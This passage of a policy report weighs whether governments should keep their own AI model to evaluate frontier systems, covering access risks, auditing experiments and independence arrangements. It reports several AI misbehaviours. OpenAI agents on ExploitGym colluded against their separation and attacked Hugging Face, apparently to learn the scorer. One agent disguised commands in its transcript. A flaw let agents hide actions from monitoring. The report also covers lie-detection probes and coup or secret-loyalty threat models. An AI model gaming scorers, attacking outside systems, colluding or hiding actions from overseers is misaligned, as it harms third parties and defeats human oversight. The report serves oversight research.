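Each of these steps gives the evaluator something that a thief or saboteur would also want. Hurel and colleagues rated the risks after three workshops with evaluators, security specialists, officials and staff from frontier companies. The table gives their ratings for six of the eight kinds of access and five of the risks. A dash means they did not consider the risk applicable.

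| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
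| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

"High" means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access to grant overall, because an intruder who obtained it could alter the model for every later user. Even queries carry a medium risk of theft, since a competitor who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copy on them.

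The ratings are the experts' judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. The matrix covers private evaluators and not government regulators, who might have better security than a small company but might also attract more determined thieves. It also includes only the risks of a developer granting access. To decide how much access to require, a government would have to weigh those risks against the danger of missing something in a system it could not examine properly.

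### Can more testing make up for less access?

A government with its own model could run far more tests than one without. Whether the extra tests make up for missing access depends on what the government wants to find out, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The paper measures how an auditor's accuracy changes with data, compute and access to a model's internals. Data means the number of queries the auditor can make or transcripts it can study, and compute means the size of the auditor's own detection program, not the number of chips.

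The detection program was a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer one question about the model under test. For each question, Goyal and colleagues did the following:

1. They collected examples for which they knew the right answer.
2. They trained a probe using a fixed amount of access, data and compute.
3. They scored it on examples it had not seen.
4. They repeated this for every combination of the three resources, 64 times each, and drew curves through the combinations that scored equally well.

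If an auditor with little access and a lot of data gets the same score as one with a lot of access and little data, more data can make up for limited access. If the score stays the same however much data the auditor adds, more testing cannot replace the missing access.

The researchers trained 1,650 tiny classifiers, each of which made a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers. One of the numbers marked which of two groups a case belonged to. The probe had to estimate each classifier's unfairness, measured as the gap between its average predictions for the two groups. With a reasonably large probe, asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

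The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs has nearly everything it needs. A government with an ordinary account could do this kind of audit without special help from the company.

**Detecting a swapped answer.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with its model's answer to a different input. It chose the most similar input that reversed the model's prediction. The researchers used another 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probe by the chance that it would rank a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

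With access only to the predictions, the probe scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The score rose by an average of 0.08 when the probe also had the number behind each prediction. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the one between them added almost nothing. With full access, the average score was about 0.69. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little improvement.

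Evaluators who use a company's interface also worry that the replies might not come from the system they think they are testing. These results suggest that a larger examining model would not settle the question from the replies alone.

**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and each model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The table shows the probe's approximate scores on the same scale as before.

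| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 30 times as many transcripts but no access to the model's internals did slightly worse than one who could see a single layer. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

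The value of access varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on the Mistral model. Full access raised the score by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, although for Mistral more data could also make up for the missing layers. A law that set the required access by testing one model could require too much or too little for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, in which a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes for the Llama and Mistral models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training transcripts usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned features peculiar to the old ones. A government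 that obtained a model's weights would therefore still need examples of the kind of deception it was looking for.

### What the probes leave open

The largest probe in any of the three tasks had 200,000 parameters, while an open-weight examining model may have a trillion. In the lie-detection task, the probe also received the text in a crude form, based on how often each word or word fragment appeared. It could not follow an argument or look up a fact. A large language model could catch many of these lies by knowing whether the statement was true. The scores for text alone therefore probably understate what a government's examiner could do with black-box access.

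That advantage disappears when the lie is about something only the model under test could reveal, such as whether it is deliberately holding back. General knowledge would not give an examiner the answer, although the model's behaviour elsewhere might contain clues.

Two of the tasks used classifiers far simpler than any commercial AI system, and the third used a benchmark instead of a realistic investigation. The plotted results show the best of 64 attempts, chosen by their scores on the test examples, so an auditor should expect the probes to do somewhat worse. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

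Goyal and colleagues also describe two earlier comparisons that used language models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams search for a secret objective in a model. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team with only the interface did not. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, because the first team had both. In the other study, lie detectors that read a model's internals were only slightly better than detectors without that access.

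These experiments support asking for some access to a model's internals when the concern is deception. They give less support to the idea that complete access would solve the problem, and none of them tested a frontier model as the examiner.

### What a state model would have added to the Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law covers only narrowly defined harms.

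OpenAI gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their report, describes the terms of that access in unusual detail. This makes it possible to ask which limits a government-owned model would have removed.

The researchers originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them more data each time they pointed out a gap. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. A government with its own model might have read the first batch faster, but it would still have needed OpenAI to provide the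 missing transcripts.

The inquiry covered seven agreed questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add, about the models involved, their instructions, and what the agents did and why. The terms excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. Investigators would have needed training records and a broader mandate to answer these excluded questions, and owning a model would not have given a government either.

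The researchers also could not question the main model involved, an unreleased internal OpenAI model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Testing a different model would not have shown whether this one would attack again or do something worse, so a government would have needed OpenAI to restore it under secure conditions.

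OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its wording, though it stood by its findings. A public body with a legal right to publish could have been less cautious, whoever owned the model it used.

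A state-owned model would have helped with the analysis itself. The transcripts were often millions of tokens each, far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident and produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits. Its hacking filters obstructed the work until the company switched them off for the researchers.

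METR warned that its AI analysts made errors and showed poor judgement. For example, they missed an agent that had disguised some of its commands in its own transcript. A government's model would have given the researchers a reader that did not come from OpenAI and had played no part in the attack. An open-weight model several months behind GPT-5.6 Sol might have missed more on its own, but it would probably have caught some of Sol's mistakes as a second reader.

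The government would also have needed enough chips. A trillion-parameter open model running on 16 of Isambard-AI's chips could read roughly three million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, ten copies of the model could read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts once in about four hours. But METR's analysts worked in large teams that went over the material repeatedly, and by the end OpenAI allowed them up to 400 million tokens a minute. Matching that rate would take about 2,200 chips, or two-fifths of Isambard-AI. OpenAI would also have had to let the transcripts leave its offices or let the government bring its model in.

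### Can a law compel access?

The European Union can already demand access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance with the law when the company's own information is not enough. The Commission can request access through the company's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

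Article 92 does not mention weights by name, so a company could dispute a request for them. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and model versions without safeguards where appropriate. But Hurel and colleagues note that the code does not define what access is appropriate.

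In the United States, three bills would replace or supplement the voluntary agreements. None had become law by the end of November 2026.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, a company could deploy the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House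 Intelligence Committee.

New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described the NSA's access as "full", but the bill's wording and the Commerce Department's regulations would determine whether the agency could take a copy of the weights. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

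The FRONTIER Act would rely on those private testers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess the companies. The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Companies would also have to report safety incidents.

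In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new provisions on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September the bill was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

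Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It is the oldest of the bills and would require the most from developers. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and developers of advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them. The department could ask for code, training data and weights. Companies that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

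All three bills will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form the party's AI policy would take.

### The companies' objections

Companies' two main reasons to resist giving access are trade secrets and security. Hurel and colleagues describe fears that outsiders could leak or steal a model's design, training data or weights, or tamper with the model itself. These fears have some basis. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Goyal and colleagues add that outsiders have used even ordinary interfaces to extract training data and to train competing models on a model's answers.

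The objections are stronger for some kinds of access than for others. A company can switch off safeguards for a state tester without handing over any weights. Training data is more sensitive, because it could help a competitor build a similar model. Developers also seem more willing to accept some forms of scrutiny. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported outside audits.

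A government that used its own model to examine companies' systems could answer part of the trade-secret objection, because transcripts of one company's unreleased system would not pass through a competitor's servers.

Having its own model could also help a government use any legal access it gained. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could deploy its model if the government missed the review deadline. The NSA would so have at most 60 days to design its tests, run them and read the results, and it would need an examining model ready on the first day.

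## What risks would a government-held model create?

A state that keeps its own model for testing takes on risks it avoids by borrowing one. Thieves could steal the model, testers could lose control of it, and officials could use it for other purposes. The department that runs it may have its own reasons for wanting a company to pass or fail, and someone has to check that the model's judgements are right. Theft and misuse matter much less if the model is a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, than if it is a company's closed model or a powerful model the state has trained itself.

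### Theft and accidents

Testers need a model that will write attacks and harmful requests without refusing, which would also make it attractive to a thief. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without filters or monitoring, and no company could cut off their access.

RAND (2024) drew up five security levels for protecting model weights after interviewing 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff from frontier companies. It defines each level by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

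| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

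At SL2, the weights stay on servers in guarded buildings, and the owner logs every sensitive action. SL3 adds a programme to catch disloyal staff, and even authorised users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the owner isolates the storage, bans other devices nearby and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to a military takeover.

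States have an advantage at the top of this scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to the know-how behind a model and concluded that companies might need government help to reach the two highest, which call for measures such as government-standard vetting and shielded rooms. But RAND includes several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In one case it cites, WikiLeaks said in 2017 that it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. The theft of a model without safeguards would be a similar loss.

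The testing institutes are probably less prepared than the spy agencies, since AISI reportedly lacked the infrastructure to study closed weights in January 2025. Companies also need better security. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3, but added that nobody states this publicly. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is still developing a standard that companies could adopt for SL5, the highest level.

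If a government hosts a company's closed weights, thieves have a second target. If each site had an independent 5% chance of theft a year, the chance of theft from at least one of them would be almost 10%. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI policy, argues that China may already be stealing American companies' weights, which would give it better access to them than the US government has. If China is doing so, another copy would make little difference to it but could still help other thieves.

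An examining model is easier to protect from being copied over the network than a commercial one because it sends out very little data. If the hardware let only 100 megabytes a day leave the machine, copying out the 1,050 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take almost 29 years. That limit would still let the model send out more than 15 million words of marks and notes every day, but it would be too tight for a company with millions of customers.

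An open-weight examiner needs much less of this protection, but it can still cause accidents. It would be dangerous if it had the open internet access that AISI gave its agents in July 2026, but a model that only grades transcripts doesn't need that access. Such a model still reads text written by an untrusted system, and RAND's list of attacks includes prompts that cause a computer to run code. The software around an examiner should therefore treat every transcript as a possible attack and prevent the examiner from running commands.

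### Putting the examiner to other uses

A model that can search transcripts for signs of sabotage could also search citizens' messages for signs of dissent. By the estimate used earlier for the Hugging Face inquiry, one copy of a trillion-parameter model on 16 chips could read about three million tokens a minute, or 4.3 billion a day. If each person writes 1,000 words of messages a day (about 1,300 tokens), that copy could read every message from three million people for about £160,000 a year in chip time.

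A government that wanted to use an open-weight model for mass domestic surveillance could download the weights without any testing programme. The programme would make this more convenient, because the machines, the staff and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would already be in place. It would also remove the restraint of needing a company's permission. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for such surveillance, but no company can block this use of an open-weight model once a government has its own copy.

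Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more extreme danger. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. The report argues that AI more capable than humans would make a coup easier in three ways:

- Military and government leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them.
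- The leaders of an AI project could build systems that were secretly loyal to them.
- Senior people in government or AI projects could gain exclusive access to superhuman skill in hacking, weapons development, planning and persuasion.

An open-weight model several months behind the frontier does not give a government abilities that others lack, but an unreleased closed model without safeguards might do so for a short time. Rivals have often caught up within months, which would shorten the government's advantage but also spread the same abilities to more people.

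Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and a government with its own examiner model could do this without help from the company that might have planted them. But an official who controlled the examiner could also make it approve a military system loyal to that official. Automation would make this easier to hide, because the official might need the silence of only the few people who write the grading instructions rather than a whole testing team.

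Davidson and colleagues want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI and to buy critical systems from several independent providers. They also want AI projects to share their systems with several parties. A law creating a government examiner could set narrower limits. It could permit only evaluation, forbid staff to load personal data onto the machine, and require them to send the usage logs to a court or a parliamentary committee. Isolating the machine would help enforce such a law, because someone would have to physically carry citizens' messages in. None of these measures would stop the leaders the coup report is about, who would be willing to ignore the courts.

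### When the state is also a customer

A government that judges whether AI is safe also buys AI and promotes its own AI industry. As a buyer, it may be reluctant to find that a model it has already installed is dangerous, and too ready to find fault with a company that has refused its terms. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how a disagreement over terms can end in an official finding against the seller.

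The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's account from a court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it demanded to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Around the same time, OpenAI announced an agreement to let the Pentagon use its models on a classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

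Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck one down and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with a company it called a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

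The majority on the D.C. Circuit panel thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

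The reported reasoning concerns the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude and does not mention test results. It still matters for testing, because an examiner has to grade refusals as good or bad. A safety institute would probably give Claude credit for declining to help with mass surveillance, while the Pentagon treated the same restriction as a threat to military operations. Whoever runs a government's examining model decides which of these views goes into its grading instructions.

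The NSA decides which American models qualify for review under the June order, and it is part of the Defense Department. Its testers could have to examine a model from a company that the department is fighting in court, or a model that the department already uses. There is no public evidence that the department's dispute with Anthropic has affected a review.

The dispute also shows that a government can cut its own testers off from a model. President Trump ordered a government-wide ban on Anthropic, but Judge Lin blocked it. If the ban had stood, the Commerce Department's testers could not have used Claude as an examiner and would presumably have lost any copy on their own machines. The ban would not have applied to an examiner built on another developer's open weights.

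The best protection is to separate the people who test AI from those who buy it. Complete separation is hard because the US testing centre is also meant to defend American technology against foreign regulation, and AISI may eventually have to test one of the "national AI champions" that Britain is funding. A government can at least set the pass criteria before it sees any results and use the same version of the evaluating model to test every company's system, which is easier if it holds that model itself.

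### Who checks the examiner?

If one model checks the government's examiner, someone has to check that model as well. This chain of checks can stop early for any fault that a person knows how to plant, because whoever planted the fault knows where it is and can tell whether the examiner found it without using a better model.

Testers can check the examiner's grading by giving it answers that people have already marked. To check how well it reviews transcripts, they can plant faults and count how many it catches. If it catches all 300 planted faults, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind.

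False alarms also matter when real faults are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 transcripts contain sabotage, and the examiner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People would have to read 1,089 flagged transcripts to find 90 real cases. They could also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but even if they found no sabotage in a sample of 300, almost 1,000 of the others could still contain it.

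A second examiner from a different maker can help to estimate how much both have missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. If one examiner finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, then:

estimated total = *a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose one examiner finds 60 faults and the other finds 50, with 40 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 75. Together they have found 70, so only five seem to be missing. But the formula is reliable only if the examiners' misses are unrelated. The counts would be the same if there were really 100 faults, with 30 still missing, and the correlation between the misses were 0.41, close to the average that Kohli measured between leading models. Testers would therefore need to measure the correlation on planted faults before they trusted the estimate.

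Favouritism is easier to test for. Testers can give the government-held model the same transcript twice, changing only the developer's name. If the marks change, the name is influencing them when it should not.

An outside body could run these trials and publish the rates of misses and false alarms for each kind of fault. It could also publish a fingerprint of the examiner's weights, which is a short code that is calculated from the weights and changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could then confirm that the model in use was the one that passed. The planted examples would have to stay secret, but the outside body would need to be free to publish the error rates without the government's permission.

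Trials would not remove the need for trust. They cannot measure how well the examiner detects forms of deception that nobody has thought to plant, and they would reveal a hidden trigger in the weights only if one of them happened to set it off. The examiner might also recognise a trial and behave differently in it, since Sonnet 4.5 and other models have sometimes remarked that they might be in a test. People outside the government would have to trust that the inspectors had chosen the faults fairly.

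### How far does the case against nationalisation apply?

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Dean Ball argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* against both nationalising frontier AI companies and licensing their models. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that nationalisation would make the industry less dynamic and could cut it off from private capital and from foreign researchers, who make up as much as half of research staff at frontier companies. He added that taxpayers might have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

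Ball argued that a licensing body would have to judge too wide a range of risks, would face political pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents, and would concentrate too much power over a technology that affects almost everything. He still supported transparency rules, federal funding for CAISI and other agencies to test for national-security risks, and a network of private organisations to verify companies' safety claims.

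Most of the case against nationalisation does not apply to a model held only for testing. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalisation as a range of controls over who keeps a model, who can use it and who decides on its release. A government with its own testing model would have these powers over that model only. Companies could still raise money and hire abroad, and taxpayers would not have to pay for huge data centres. The objection about foreign researchers would still apply if the model were kept on a classified site, where few of them could work.

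Ball's worry about political pressure applies in full, as the White House's influence over the US centre shows. How much his worry about concentrated power applies depends on what happens after a bad result. The company can still release its model if the government only gives advice, but if a law makes release depend on the result, the examiner becomes part of a licensing system and its mistakes can keep a product off the market.

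According to SmarterX, an AI education company, Ball argued in June that a new executive order had already created a de facto licensing regime in the US, although the order was officially voluntary. Willison (2026) quotes his argument that companies have only a few months to profit from a new model before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is costly. An examining model that was ready before a review began could shorten the delay.

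*New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports Dean Ball's warning that putting AI oversight inside intelligence agencies could restrict access to frontier models and threaten civil liberties. Ball was joining OpenAI at the time, and the company has a commercial interest in fewer controls. He also complained that the June export controls came with about 90 minutes' notice, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He said the controls confirmed foreign partners' fear that the Americans would turn the models off when they got angry. This gives testing bodies outside the United States a reason to keep a model that the US government cannot switch off.

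## What other arrangements could make evaluation independent?

The main alternatives to a government-held model give evaluators more access to a company more than they give them an examining model the company does not control. Private auditors and evaluators who work in a developer's offices can see records that an outside model could not, but so far the developer has usually set the terms. A clearing house could stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Public test tools let anyone with access to the system repeat a test.

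| Arrangement | Who controls the examining AI | Who controls access to the model under test | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-held model | The government | The developer, unless a law compels access | Taxpayers | The government |
| Private auditor hired by the developer | The auditor, or the company that supplies its AI | The developer, by contract | The developer | The auditor, within the contract |
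| Embedded evaluator | Often the developer, which supplies the machines | The developer | It varies; the developer may pay only for computing | The evaluator, after the developer's redactions |
| Clearing house | The auditor, or the company that supplies its AI | The developer, once it has joined | Developers, through a common fund | It depends on the clearing house's rules |
| Public test tools | Whoever runs the test | The developer | The public body that builds them, and each user | Anyone who runs the test |

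### Private auditors under public rules

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, check developers' safety and security claims against confidential records, staff interviews and the internals of models. According to the paper, AI now gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. The paper lists as one advantage of private auditing that the public would not have to rely entirely on governments to have the expertise, capacity and agility for the work.

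The US centre's small budget and lack of a director are good examples of what worries them, but AISI's staff and early access to some models count against their view. A private auditor would also have as much trouble as AISI keeping its tests hard enough.

Brundage and colleagues still want governments involved. Under their proposal, policymakers would set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Public agencies would require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially those used in health and defence. A state testing body with its own model could work alongside these arrangements.

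The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organisation. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

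Control of the examining AI matters more at the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could summarise records that are too sensitive to show to auditors directly. If the company's own model writes the summary, the auditors have to trust the company they are auditing, so they would need a model that the company could not alter.

An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and call for auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from industry jobs. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of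 evaluation. They know the work well, but their organisations could gain from a larger market for it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. The problem arose during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

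On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting independent evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

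More than 100 people in the field signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make embedded evaluation credible. They said evaluators should have full editorial control, and that no frontier company should own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

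Anthropic started first, in October, by giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

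**OpenAI** named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal activity. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to public evaluation.

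Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although embedded evaluators are better placed than anyone else outside the company to study those models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

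Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

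In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The terms support his argument, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. No assessment under the September pledges is known to have produced a public report by the end of November.

The pledges also don't specify whose AI the evaluators will use. Transluce may bring some of its own tools, but OpenAI provides the devices and computing. The evaluators could therefore end up relying on the developer's models to read its transcripts, as the outside researchers did in the Hugging Face inquiry.

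### Does access produce evidence?

Embedding does not solve the problem named in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator may see everything it asks for and still be unable to prove its conclusion to anyone else.

In a separate project at Anthropic, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

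Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a government tester with a security clearance.

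METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the agreement did not let the evaluators disclose redactions on their own. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

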